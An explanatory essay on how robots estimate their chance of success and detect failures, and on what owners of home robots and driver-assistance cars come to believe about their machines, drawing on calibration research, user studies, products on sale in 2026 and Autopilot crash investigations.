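A robot's estimates are calibrated if it succeeds 80% of the time when it reports 80%, and likewise for every other figure. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) describes the usual ways of measuring this. *Expected calibration error* is calculated by grouping attempts with similar estimates, finding the gap between the average estimate and the actual success rate in each group, and averaging those gaps, with more weight for larger groups. The *Brier score* is the average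 of (c − y)², where *c* is the estimate and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better on both measures.

Neither measure directly gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt looked riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose the couple have 100 good glasses to wash, half of them dry and half wet. The robot would rack 48 of the 50 dry ones safely and 32 of the 50 wet ones. The couple hand over a glass only if the robot's estimate is at least 90%. They gain *b* for each glass it racks and lose 9*b* for each one it breaks. The table compares three sets of estimates that the robot might give:

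| Estimate for dry and wet glasses | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Glasses handed over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 | None | 0 |
| 96% and 64% | 0 | 0.134 | 0.75 | 50 dry | Gain of 30*b* |
| 99% and 91% | 0.15 | 0.171 | 0.75 | All 100 | Loss of 100*b* |

The robot that always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, but the couple can't use its estimates to work out which glasses they can safely hand over. The one that reports 99% and 91% ranks the glasses correctly, but its figure for wet glasses is far too high, and the couple end up with 20 broken ones. To be useful, estimates need to differ between easy and hard jobs and be about right near the threshold.

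### Estimates from the robot's choice of movements

The simplest estimate uses numbers that some policies already compute. OpenVLA describes each movement with seven settings, such as how far to turn the wrist and whether to close the gripper, and assigns a probability to every possible value of each setting. The average probability of the seven chosen values can serve as an estimate of success. But this average measures how strongly the policy favours its next movement, and it can be high even after the glass has broken.

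Zollo and Zemel tested such estimates on 22 combinations of models and sets of simulated tasks. For estimates made before the first movement, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. OpenVLA had the worst result, on a set of long tasks at which it succeeded 53% of the time.

Although the error of 0.046 is low, the model's Brier score was higher (worse) in all 22 cases than it would have been if the model had always reported its average success rate. A robot with a success rate of *p* that always reported *p* would have a Brier score of p(1 − p). For example, OpenVLA succeeded at 82.8% of attempts in one set of tasks and scored 0.150, while always reporting 82.8% would have scored 0.142. A robot doesn't know its success rate at a new job, so it couldn't report that instead, but an owner who had the measured rate would have done better to use it than the raw estimates.

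Averaging the policy's estimates over 20 wordings of the same request cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. Estimates also improved as a task went on, until about halfway through, then levelled off or got worse. A robot could therefore approach a wine glass and check its estimate again before touching it. In one simulated attempt, confidence dropped sharply before the gripper reached a wine bottle that it later knocked over. In another, confidence fell below the proposed limit even though the attempt succeeded, so the robot would have stopped unnecessarily.

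Engineers can also train a policy so that its confidence reflects success. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) adjusted OpenVLA to be more confident in successful attempts than in failed attempts at the same task. In simulation, this raised the AUROC from 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.74. However, the average success rate fell from 58% to 55%, and the cause is unclear because the experiment had only three training runs and 100 test set-ups.

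A small separate program that read the unmodified policy's internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.64, and Godwin's data weren't enough to show that retraining the policy was better. A separate program has the advantage for owners that it doesn't change the robot's behaviour. Retraining might change which jobs the robot fails at, as a software update can.

### Failure detectors

*SAFE* uses a small, separate network that reads the policy's internal activity and gives a failure score throughout the attempt. The network learns from successful and failed attempts at many tasks. The approach relies on the observation that a failing policy's internal activity looks similar across different tasks. The detector's two versions averaged AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82 for tasks they were trained on and 0.77 and 0.78 for new ones. Scores based on movement probabilities reached at most 0.62 for new tasks.

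*SAFE* decides when the robot should raise an alarm using *conformal prediction*, which sets the alarm level from earlier successes. To limit false alarms to 10% of successful attempts, engineers record the failure scores during many successes and choose a level that the scores never exceed in 90% of them. This level can change during an attempt. The 10% limit holds for later successes only if they resemble the recorded ones, and those in a new kitchen may not. *SAFECAST* (2026) uses deliberately altered scenes to train the detector and set the alarm level, and it detects failures better than *SAFE* when conditions change.

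An owner could watch for three signs of failure without a detector: rapid, jerky movements, endless repetition of the same action, and a default action that doesn't fit the scene. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two ways of detecting such failures. Checking whether successive planned movements agree works well for jerky movements, while measuring how unusual the policy's internal activity is tends to work better for the other two.

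### Similarity to past successes

Another approach is to measure how familiar the current situation is. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) labels every moment of the successful demonstrations with a list of random values, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the labels. The labels can't be inferred from the scene, so the network's best prediction for a situation that occurs *n* times is the average of its *n* labels. The square of that average has an expected value of 1/*n*, so the squared output is about 1 for a situation that occurred once and about 0.01 for one that occurred 100 times. A large squared output means that the robot is in a situation its demonstrations rarely covered.

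The method also accounts for how far the task has progressed, since an open gripper is normal before the robot grasps a cup but a bad sign after it has lifted one. A small set of labelled successes and failures is enough to convert the output into a probability of success.

In simulation with the model π0.5, VLAConf had an AUROC of 0.876 and a Brier score of 0.068, compared with a Brier score of 0.094 for always reporting the average success rate. Always reporting the average gave a lower calibration error (0.017 against 0.062), but like the robot that always reports 80%, it couldn't identify any failures.

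The results with a real arm are less impressive. The arm put a cup on a table in 48 of 50 attempts, put a toy duck in a cooker in 43 of 53, and folded a towel in 24 of 48. For the towel, VLAConf's Brier score was 0.271, worse than the 0.250 it would have scored by reporting 50% every time. Always reporting the task's actual success rate would also have scored slightly better on the other two tasks. Nobody could know these rates exactly in advance, and 151 attempts is a small test. Still, a couple who had watched all 48 towel attempts would have had little reason to prefer the robot's estimates to their own tally.

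### Rehearsal in a simulated world

A robot could also estimate its chance of success by simulating the job in a world model, like the one that Singh and colleagues used to explain failures. If it racked the couple's crystal glass in 14 of 20 simulations, it would report 70%. It could do this for a job that the couple have only just thought of, whereas the probabilities in a capability description come from questioning the robot in advance. But the estimate's accuracy would depend on how well the world model predicts a glass slipping.

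Something must also judge whether each rehearsal succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 AI models as judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best model had a *balanced accuracy* of 0.77, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it identified correctly. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to label the attempt a success.

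This bias can badly inflate an estimate. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successes but only 64% of failures, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.77. If a robot succeeds in 20% of its rehearsals, the judge will report success in about 47% of them (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.36).

Judges did well when they could judge success from an object's movement. They did little better than chance when success depended on whether two things touched, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks of this kind. Such contact can determine whether a glass is resting on the rack or about to fall. Zooming in on the important part of the picture helped slightly, and newer models may do better. Navasardyan and colleagues also cite WorldGym, which uses the language model GPT-4o to judge attempts generated by a world model. GPT-4o had scored 0.89 on one set of labelled recordings, but it may not be as accurate on generated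 ones.

### Explaining a failure so that people can fix it

When a robot stops, the couple need to know what to do about it. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, simulated a robot that carried objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter and got stuck for one of six reasons, such as the object being missing, hidden or too far away. People had to identify the cause and choose a solution, first without explanations and then, in most groups, with them.

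The shortest explanation included only the action that had failed, such as finding the object. Others added the reason (for example, the object was hidden from view), the last action the robot had completed, or both. The researchers recruited 80 people and excluded ten who made no mistakes in the first round. People improved significantly more at identifying the cause of a failure when the explanation included the reason. Adding both the reason and the last completed action worked best overall and was particularly useful for faults inside the robot, which people couldn't see in the pictures.

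In a second experiment, with 41 people after exclusions, a network trained on failures in the kitchen generated explanations of failures in a simulated office. People who read these explanations improved significantly more at identifying causes than people who had none, and about as much as people who read explanations written by hand. The evidence that the network's explanations also helped people choose better solutions was weaker (p = 0.06). On average, versions of the network gave the right explanation about 82% of the time, so an owner could sometimes move the wrong object.

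These experiments show that people can use a correct diagnosis, but a learned policy's failures are hard to diagnose. Das and colleagues' robot had separate steps for finding, grasping and lifting an object, and each step produced a signal showing whether it had worked. A network that turns camera images directly into movements has no such steps. The experiments also didn't test whether people could predict the next failure. Someone who reads that a cup was too far away may learn to put cups closer in future, or may only move that cup.

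### Reasons given as chances of success

A robot can also use its estimates to explain a choice. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of answer to questions such as why a robot arm didn't move left. One gave the arm's action values, 0.161 for moving left and 0.465 for grabbing an object. The other gave its chances of finishing the task after each action, 38.4% and 60.8%.

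The researchers recruited 228 people and analysed the answers of 183, after removing those who had finished suspiciously fast. The 84 with little knowledge of machine learning gave the percentages an average usefulness rating of 7.56 out of 10, and the action values 1.94. They also preferred answers that compared two actions over answers about only one. The 22 experts found both the percentages and the action values useful.

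The action values were a weak baseline, since people who don't know the scale can't interpret a figure like 0.161. The study also measured only how useful people found the answers, and earlier experiments show that such ratings are a poor guide to how well people predict what an agent will do.

The percentages can be misleading too. One of the methods behind them converts an action value Q directly into a probability:

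P ≈ ½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1,

where R is the total reward for finishing the task, and the method cuts off any result below 0 or above 1. But discounting lowers an action value when the reward comes later. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives an 89% chance to a glass that is certain to reach the rack at step 50, and 78% to one that is certain to get there at step 100. The couple would think that the slower route was riskier when both always succeed.

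### Showing a limit through movement

Some limits are easier to show than to describe. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) had robots use movement to show what they were trying to do and why they couldn't. Their method looks for the motion most similar to completing the task, within the robot's physical limits. For example, a robot that can't lift a full casserole dish could grip the handles and make a lifting motion while the dish stays in place. An onlooker could then see that the robot was trying to lift the dish and that the dish was too heavy, which wouldn't be clear if the robot had just stopped beside the stove. In a user study, such movements helped people understand both the goal and the obstacle, and made them more willing to work with the robot again.

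The method works only for limits the robot has already identified. Acting out a failed attempt is also a bad idea when it could break something.

### Asking for help

A robot that can estimate its chance of success can ask for help when the estimate is low. Huang and colleagues tested this on 300 simulated attempts, using a second, expert policy as the helper. Without help, the robot succeeded 88.7% of the time. When the expert stepped in briefly during the 10% of attempts that VLAConf rated as riskiest, the success rate rose to 94.7%, cutting failures from 34 to 16. Help in randomly chosen attempts raised it only to 89.7%. The researchers chose the riskiest attempts from complete recordings, so a robot that had to decide during the task might do less well. A human helper might also tire of frequent requests, which the expert policy could not.

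Suppose a couple's robot would succeed at 90 of 100 jobs, and its detector catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successes. The robot will ask for help 17 times, nine of them unnecessarily, and two jobs will fail without a request. The couple will lose most of the detector's benefit if they start to ignore the requests, but if they rely on them, they may stop watching the jobs for which the robot doesn't ask.

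Sometimes a robot needs clarification from the user rather than physical help. Zollo and Zemel cite KnowNo, a 2023 system for robots that use a language model to plan their actions. If someone asks such a robot to put a glass away, the language model might rate both the cupboard and the dishwasher as plausible. KnowNo uses conformal prediction to set how plausible an option must be to be kept, so that the right one is kept at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. If more than one option is left, the robot asks the user which is right. This can keep a dirty glass out of the cupboard, but it doesn't show whether the robot will drop the glass.

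The couple can learn about a limit from a request for help only if they can work out what prompted it. This would be easier if the robot gave a reason of the kind that Das and colleagues tested. Otherwise, they would have to vary the glass and the lighting one at a time, as they would after a failure, and see when the robot asks again.

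## What owners of home robots and driver-assistance cars come to believe

The couple will live with their robot for far longer than most experiments last. Longer use gives people more evidence about a machine, but also more time to settle into a wrong idea of it. A few researchers have followed people who lived or worked with a robot for weeks or months. These robots were simpler than those companies now sell for general housework, and followed rules that engineers had written.

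### Five weeks with a patrolling robot

Gebellí and colleagues put their robot in the rehabilitation unit of a healthcare centre that mainly treats elderly people. It worked day and night for five weeks, entered 7,656 rooms, and alerted the nursing staff by phone when it detected a person on the floor, a patient standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open. Only two of the 31 staff in the study had taken an active part in designing the system.

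The staff filled in a questionnaire before and right after an introductory session, and then every week, for a total of 105 questionnaires. Each of the six questions about the robot had five possible answers, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The researchers sorted the questions by whether each person had had a chance to learn the answer. For example, anyone who worked alongside the robot could see what it did after a closed-door alarm, but the app explained how it detects a closed door only to people who pressed a button marked "explain me more".

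The introductory session improved people's understanding of what it covered. Among the 19 people who answered both before and after, accuracy on questions about that material rose from 13% to 42%, and their ratings of their own understanding rose from 0.14 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions about material the session hadn't covered, accuracy went from 24% to 30%, which could easily be chance, but people's ratings of their understanding still rose from 0.16 to 0.41. The session seems to have made them feel that they understood the robot in general, including things nobody had told them about.

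This gap was wider among people who had used the robot more. The more hours people had spent logged in to the app, the better they thought they understood the robot, both on questions they could have learned to answer (a correlation of 0.62) and on those they couldn't (0.30). Their accuracy hardly changed with use on the first kind of question (0.10, not statistically significant) and got worse on the second (−0.40). Laboratory experiments had already shown that people can feel they understand an agent when they don't, but here people who had used the robot more also tended to be more mistaken about some of its workings.

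Gebellí and colleagues think that the robot worked differently from what people intuitively expected, and that daily contact with it did not correct those expectations. The sorting of the questions may also have contributed, because when people asked for an explanation, the researchers moved the matching question into the learnable group. The heavy users left in the other group were therefore those who had never asked.

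Simply being around the robot had a less certain effect. Questionnaire ratings were higher among people who had worked near the robot for at least a month than among people in their first week, but none of the differences was significant.

As the weeks passed, the staff also increasingly credited their own use of the robot for answers they had earlier credited to the introductory session. They said that many of their moderately confident answers were guesses.

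These results come from a small and changing group, because shifts and holidays limited each round of questionnaires to about 15 people. The analysis of hours drew on 67 questionnaires from at most 31 people, so they are not 67 independent pieces of evidence. The study also had no comparison group that used the robot without answering the same questions every week.

Most of the questions were about how the robot works rather than when it fails, but knowing how it works can help people predict its failures. The robot reports a closed door when it can't find a path into the room. A nurse who knows this might guess that a laundry trolley left in an open doorway could set off the alarm, while one who thinks the robot looks for the door handle would have no reason to expect it.

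### How vacuum owners learn

Owners of robot vacuums can learn their machines' limits more easily, because the failures do little harm and usually leave the evidence in place. *Service Robots in the Domestic Environment* (Forlizzi and DiSalvo, 2006) studied households that used the Roomba, an early robot vacuum. The Roombas of that time had no learned policy and no map. They drove until they bumped into something, then turned and carried on, sometimes circling or following walls. An owner who found the machine stuck under the sofa, or with a rug's tassels wound round its brush, knew at once what had stopped it.

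People responded by changing their homes. They picked up toys and cables before a run, tucked in tassels and moved furniture. Forlizzi and DiSalvo concluded that homes and robots have to adapt to each other. In *Domestic Robot Ecology*, Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010) studied this process for longer, giving Roombas to 30 households and following them for six months. People formed expectations before the robot arrived, tried it out, and then adjusted their routines and rooms. Sung and colleagues found that the novelty took about two months to wear off, longer than most studies of robots last.

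Rearranging a room is a sensible way to handle a robot's limits, and owners can do it without understanding how the machine works. But a family that always lifts the cables will never find out whether a newer vacuum can drive round them. They may also come to think the vacuum is more reliable than it is, because it runs only in a room they have prepared. It could still get tangled if a guest leaves a phone charger on the floor.

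Owners have less evidence about the limits of a policy that turns camera images into movements, because the scene of a failure may hold no clue to its cause. The vacuum studies therefore show how people learn a robot's limits when its failures are visible, recur in the same place and do little damage. Neither study tested whether people could predict what the vacuum would do in a new room, so the studies don't show how accurate the owners' beliefs were. Sung and colleagues gave the vacuums away, which reduced a common bias toward early buyers of a new kind of machine, who tend to like machines.

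### What people want explained

An owner who can't see the cause of a failure needs an explanation. In *Breaching the Future*, Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019) asked what sort of explanation people would want from a home that acts by itself. In two group sessions of about 75 minutes, they showed 32 people cartoons of a man and his automated house. In the pleasant version, the house regulates the temperature, restocks the fridge and saves energy without bothering him. In the unpleasant one, windows open for no apparent reason, lights go off while he is using them, and the house sends his car away for recycling because of its emissions.

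At first the participants liked the idea and dismissed the problems as early faults that would be fixed. They began to object when they imagined the system in their own homes. They wanted to know its motive, particularly whose interests it served. One participant imagined a house that orders a spare part for the washing machine from a supplier that suits the manufacturer better than the owner. They also wanted the system to give the reason for each action as part of the action, before the car had gone.

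Participants did not ask to see the inner workings. One said that people already live with gas boilers they don't understand, and another replied that they do understand the thermostat, because it is simple. Nilsson and colleagues conclude that people need an explanation at about that level. For a kitchen robot, this might be "I leave stemmed glasses because I often drop them".

Nilsson and colleagues cite research by Yang and Newman, who found that owners of the Nest, a thermostat that learns from the household's habits, often had trouble understanding what it did. A simple temperature dial is easy to understand because it does one thing, but when the device chooses the temperature, a person has to know what it has learned.

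Some of the participants' requirements were about the household, so even a perfect explanation of how the machine works wouldn't meet them. They didn't want windows to open while nobody was home, however hot it was, or a five-year-old to be able to order popcorn just by asking. A robot may be able to do a job at a time when it shouldn't, so owners also have to learn which of their unspoken rules it follows.

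Twenty of the participants worked at the researchers' university and the other 12 were attending a technology festival. None lived with the system they were discussing. The study is good evidence of the questions people raise when they imagine such a home, but it can't show which answers would help them predict what the system will do. The kind of explanation people prefer has often been a poor guide to which kind helps them predict a system.

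### General-purpose robots on sale in 2026

By late 2026 a household in the United States could order a robot that its maker advertises for several kinds of chore. The best known is NEO, a humanoid 5 feet 6 inches tall, made by 1X. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced it in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month for a later subscription, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. It runs on Redwood AI, 1X's learned model for household tasks.

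1X has given buyers several different impressions of what its NEO home robot can do alone. On the product page, *NEO*, the company writes that the robot "works autonomously by default" and that owners can schedule a human expert to guide it remotely through any chore it doesn't know. On the order page, 1X promises early owners "basic autonomy" that will grow. In the launch announcement, Jang and colleagues say NEO can open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day, and they list folding laundry among the chores it takes on at the click of a button. But on the order page, 1X uses laundry as its example of a complex task for which an expert steps in. A buyer who had read only the announcement might reasonably expect NEO to fold laundry without human help.

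Other limits are clearer. NEO can't pick up things that are very heavy, hot or sharp, according to remarks by 1X's chief executive in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. An owner doesn't need to know anything about neural networks to see that this rules out kitchen knives and a pan straight from the stove. The product page also gives the robot's walking speed, noise level and carrying capacity, but its specifications don't include a success rate for any chore.

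Weave Robotics sells a robot designed for a narrower set of chores. The Isaac 1 has wheels instead of legs and claws instead of fingers, and costs $7,999 or $449 a month (Popa, 2026, *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*). It collects dirty clothes, folds and puts away clean ones, makes the bed, and tidies up shoes and toys, but it doesn't load or run the washing machine. Weave says a person may take over remotely for tricky tasks. TechRadar points out that it isn't clear how the robot can tell which clothes are dirty.

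The Nori A3 costs $1,688. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes it as a robot that learns tasks and that users can customise. An owner who teaches a robot a task knows which examples it has seen, but not how far it will generalise from them. Tuesday Labs, a New York startup, takes $200 deposits for a two-legged robot called Voxel, but *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that deliveries will start in 2028 or later and that the hardware still needs a major redesign.

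Prospective buyers who watch videos of robots will often be unable to tell whether the robot is acting autonomously. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked how ten videos from robot makers were labelled in October 2026. Three, all from one company, stated that the robot was acting autonomously, and one was partly labelled. Five gave no indication, and the tenth had no captions to check. The sample is small, and a label is only the maker's claim. But a viewer who sees a humanoid robot load a dishwasher in an unlabelled video learns that its hands can do the job, and perhaps nothing about its policy.

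### When a person is at the controls

People already generalise from one success to others, and remote operation makes this worse because the success may be the operator's rather than the machine's. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) reported that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it before its launch. A year later, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. 1X's phrase "by default" specifies how a job starts but not how often the robot finishes it alone, so 1X's wording and the magazine's description could both be accurate for different chores.

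Owners of the home robot NEO should find it fairly easy to know which chores a person is doing remotely, because they book the operator themselves. Operators control NEO only at the owner's request, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. The same article reports that the Chinese company Unitree tells its customers to expect remote operation for most tasks.

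Short interventions in the middle of a job are harder to keep track of. Weave's earlier robot, Isaac 0, stands in one place and folds a load of laundry in 30 to 90 minutes. New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry* reports that the robot can fold T-shirts, long-sleeved tops and shorts by itself but needs help with trousers, underwear and pillowcases. A remote worker helps by taking control for 5 to 10 seconds to correct a fold. Someone who comes back an hour later sees the folded clothes but no sign of these corrections.

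Suppose a load contains 60 T-shirts and 40 pillowcases. The robot folds 57 T-shirts properly without help. It would spoil every pillowcase, but an operator steps in each time and 38 come out well. The owner sees a 95% success rate for both and has no reason to think the robot is worse at folding pillowcases. If the internet connection fails, or the company stops paying for operators, the rate for T-shirts stays at 95% and the rate for pillowcases falls to zero. A tally of past successes is normally good evidence about the same job in the same home, but here it is useless unless it also records who did the work.

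Weave's list of garments prevents much of this confusion, and it is closer to a capability description than anything in NEO's specifications. It sorts jobs by a property the owner can see and shows which ones the machine can do by itself. A log in the app could show which items the machine handled by itself in each load by marking those an operator touched.

An owner may care whether a robot folds laundry on its own or with a remote worker's help, even when the laundry always comes out folded, because the worker sees through the robot's cameras. Isaac 0 sends remote workers pictures from its head and wrist but no sound. Weave has declined to say whether the footage trains its AI, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*. A couple who don't want a stranger looking into their bedroom can't use the robot for a pillowcase that it can't fold without an operator.

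Both companies also expect their robots to do a growing share of the work. 1X tells owners that an expert session gets the chore done and helps NEO learn. The robot's limits may therefore change, but an owner who books an expert for laundry every week has no direct way to notice when the robot can do it alone. Nobody has yet published a study of what owners believe about these robots that is comparable to the work on vacuums, and the nearest evidence comes from cars.

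### What drivers think their cars can do

Millions of people have driven cars with partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching the road. In most of these systems, trained networks recognise lane markings and other vehicles in camera images, but engineers wrote the rules that turn this information into steering and braking. General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, and Tesla's Autopilot all worked this way in the years covered by the main surveys and crash investigations. Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, began relying on a learned policy in early 2024, when version 12 replaced most of the hand-written code for city streets with a single network trained on video of people driving.

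Many owners have wrong beliefs about even simple systems. McDonald, Carney and McGehee (2018) surveyed owners of recent cars for *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. Nearly 80% of those with blind-spot monitoring didn't know its limits, or wrongly believed that it could do things such as reliably detect bicycles and cars passing at very high speed. About a quarter of people with this system or a similar one for reversing felt comfortable relying on it without looking. Blind-spot monitoring only switches on a warning light, so it is much easier to describe than a housework robot, and its limits were in the manual.

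People may forget a limit they have only read about. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) studied 15 people learning to use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Each drove the same route ten times over several weeks and answered questions about what the system could do. Their understanding of the system improved quickly over the first few drives and then stabilized. They tended to forget limits they had read about but never encountered on the road. The researchers recommend reminding drivers of such limits from time to time.

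This finding is probably the most useful one in the driving literature for owners of household robots. Owners are least likely to witness rare failures, and so most likely to forget what the manual said about them. The robot or its app would have to remind them, ideally when they first hand the robot something fragile, such as crystal.

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2022) reports a survey of about 600 people, roughly 200 for each of three systems, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. Although none of the cars could drive itself, 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, as did 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users.

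The differences between the systems are hard to interpret because drivers were not assigned their cars at random. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads and uses a camera to check that they are looking ahead, while ProPILOT Assist at that time required hands on the wheel. This difference might teach people to expect more of Super Cruise. But people who already wanted a car that drives itself may have been more likely to buy one with Super Cruise or Autopilot, and the survey can't separate this from what they learned on the road. The survey also relies on drivers' accounts of their own behaviour, which they may have understated.

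Watching people drive avoids the second problem. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues at the same institute reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The drivers covered more than 12,000 miles with the system on, and the cars issued 3,858 warnings to pay attention. Over the month, drivers responded to the warnings faster and let go of the wheel sooner after a warning stopped. They had formed an accurate mental model of the system that monitors the driver. This helped them satisfy the monitor while attending to other things, but it didn't teach them when Autopilot would fail. A home robot that asks its owner to confirm every risky job could likewise teach the owner to tap "yes" before reading the question.

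### Product names

More people see a system's name than read its manual. In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2019) asked more than 2,000 drivers about five systems, giving them only the systems' names and not the makers. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPILOT Assist". About 6% thought it would be safe to nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the others.

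Differences between the buyers of different cars can't explain this result, because each person answered about only some of the names. But many participants had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so their answers may reflect news stories and videos as well as the name. Most participants also weren't owners, and someone who has used Autopilot for a year has better evidence of what it can do than its name.

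In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) taught 90 people about the same system, using invented names to remove the effect of reputation. They told one group it was called "AutonoDrive" and emphasised what it could do, and told the other it was called "DriveAssist" and emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to overestimate the system, and more of them thought it would be safe to do other things while driving.

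This experiment used random assignment, so it is good evidence that an introduction can change what people believe a machine can do. It doesn't show how much of the change came from the name, since the name and the training changed together. It was also too short to show whether the effect of a careful introduction lasts through months of uneventful driving, and the results from Beggiato's drivers give some reason to doubt that it does.

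### Crashes and overreliance

A wrong belief about what Autopilot could do may have contributed to a driver's death in March 2018, when a Tesla using the system steered into a concrete barrier at a motorway exit in Mountain View, California. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car left its lane because of the system's limitations, and that the driver didn't react because they were distracted, probably by a phone game, and relied too much on Autopilot.

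The driver had told his wife and a friend that the car steered towards that barrier, and data from an earlier trip showed him correcting it there. He had learned more about the car's limits than most owners do, but this didn't protect him on a day when his attention was elsewhere. Knowing a limit helps only if the owner remembers it at the right moment and can act on it. This is a reason for owners of household robots to act in advance, for example by putting crystal in a cupboard the robot can't open.

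The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In April 2024 it published its findings on the 467 that remained after excluding those with too little information or another clear cause. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough detail to judge, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It described a critical gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

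These figures are strong evidence that some drivers stop watching the road and that some of them die as a result. They can't show how dangerous the system is, or how common the mistaken belief is, because they leave out journeys without a crash. Suppose drivers were inattentive in 80% of the crashes. That would point to inattention as a cause if they were inattentive for only 20% of the time they used Autopilot, but not if they were inattentive for 80% of it. The crash count is also incomplete because, according to the agency, Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, which make up only about 18% of crashes reported to the police.

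Investigators also infer a driver's beliefs from what the driver did. A person who plays a game at the wheel may think the car can handle the road, or may know it can't and take the risk anyway, as people did when they used phones in ordinary cars. Better information would help the first driver but do little for the second.

In October 2025 the regulator also opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving, a learned system, after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as driving through red lights or into an oncoming lane. Some complainants said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. A driver can't easily learn such a limit by watching, because by the rule of three, a car that has stopped at 300 red lights in a row could still be running one in 100.

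### The dispute over Tesla's names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla answered that it had always told drivers to stay attentive. In effect, the two sides disagreed about whether a warning in the small print corrects the impression the name gives. During the dispute, Tesla changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

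In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing had been deceptive. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the department first gave the company time to correct its marketing. In February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licences and that Tesla had stopped using the term "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla went to court that month to overturn the finding.

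The case established what a company may call its product in one state, based on what the words would lead a reasonable buyer to think. It didn't measure what Tesla's owners believed. Repeating Teoh's survey with the new name would show whether "(Supervised)" changes what drivers expect. The same method could test what buyers expect when a sales page for a household robot says "autonomous by default".

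European law regulates the instructions too. The EU's Machinery Directive requires the instructions for a machine such as a household robot to describe its intended use, the kinds of misuse that experience has shown to be likely, and the risks that remain despite its safe design. The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. The AI Act also requires instructions to state a system's capabilities and limits if the Act classes the system as high-risk, though household robots are not necessarily in that class. Under a delay that the EU institutions agreed in May 2026, this duty starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.
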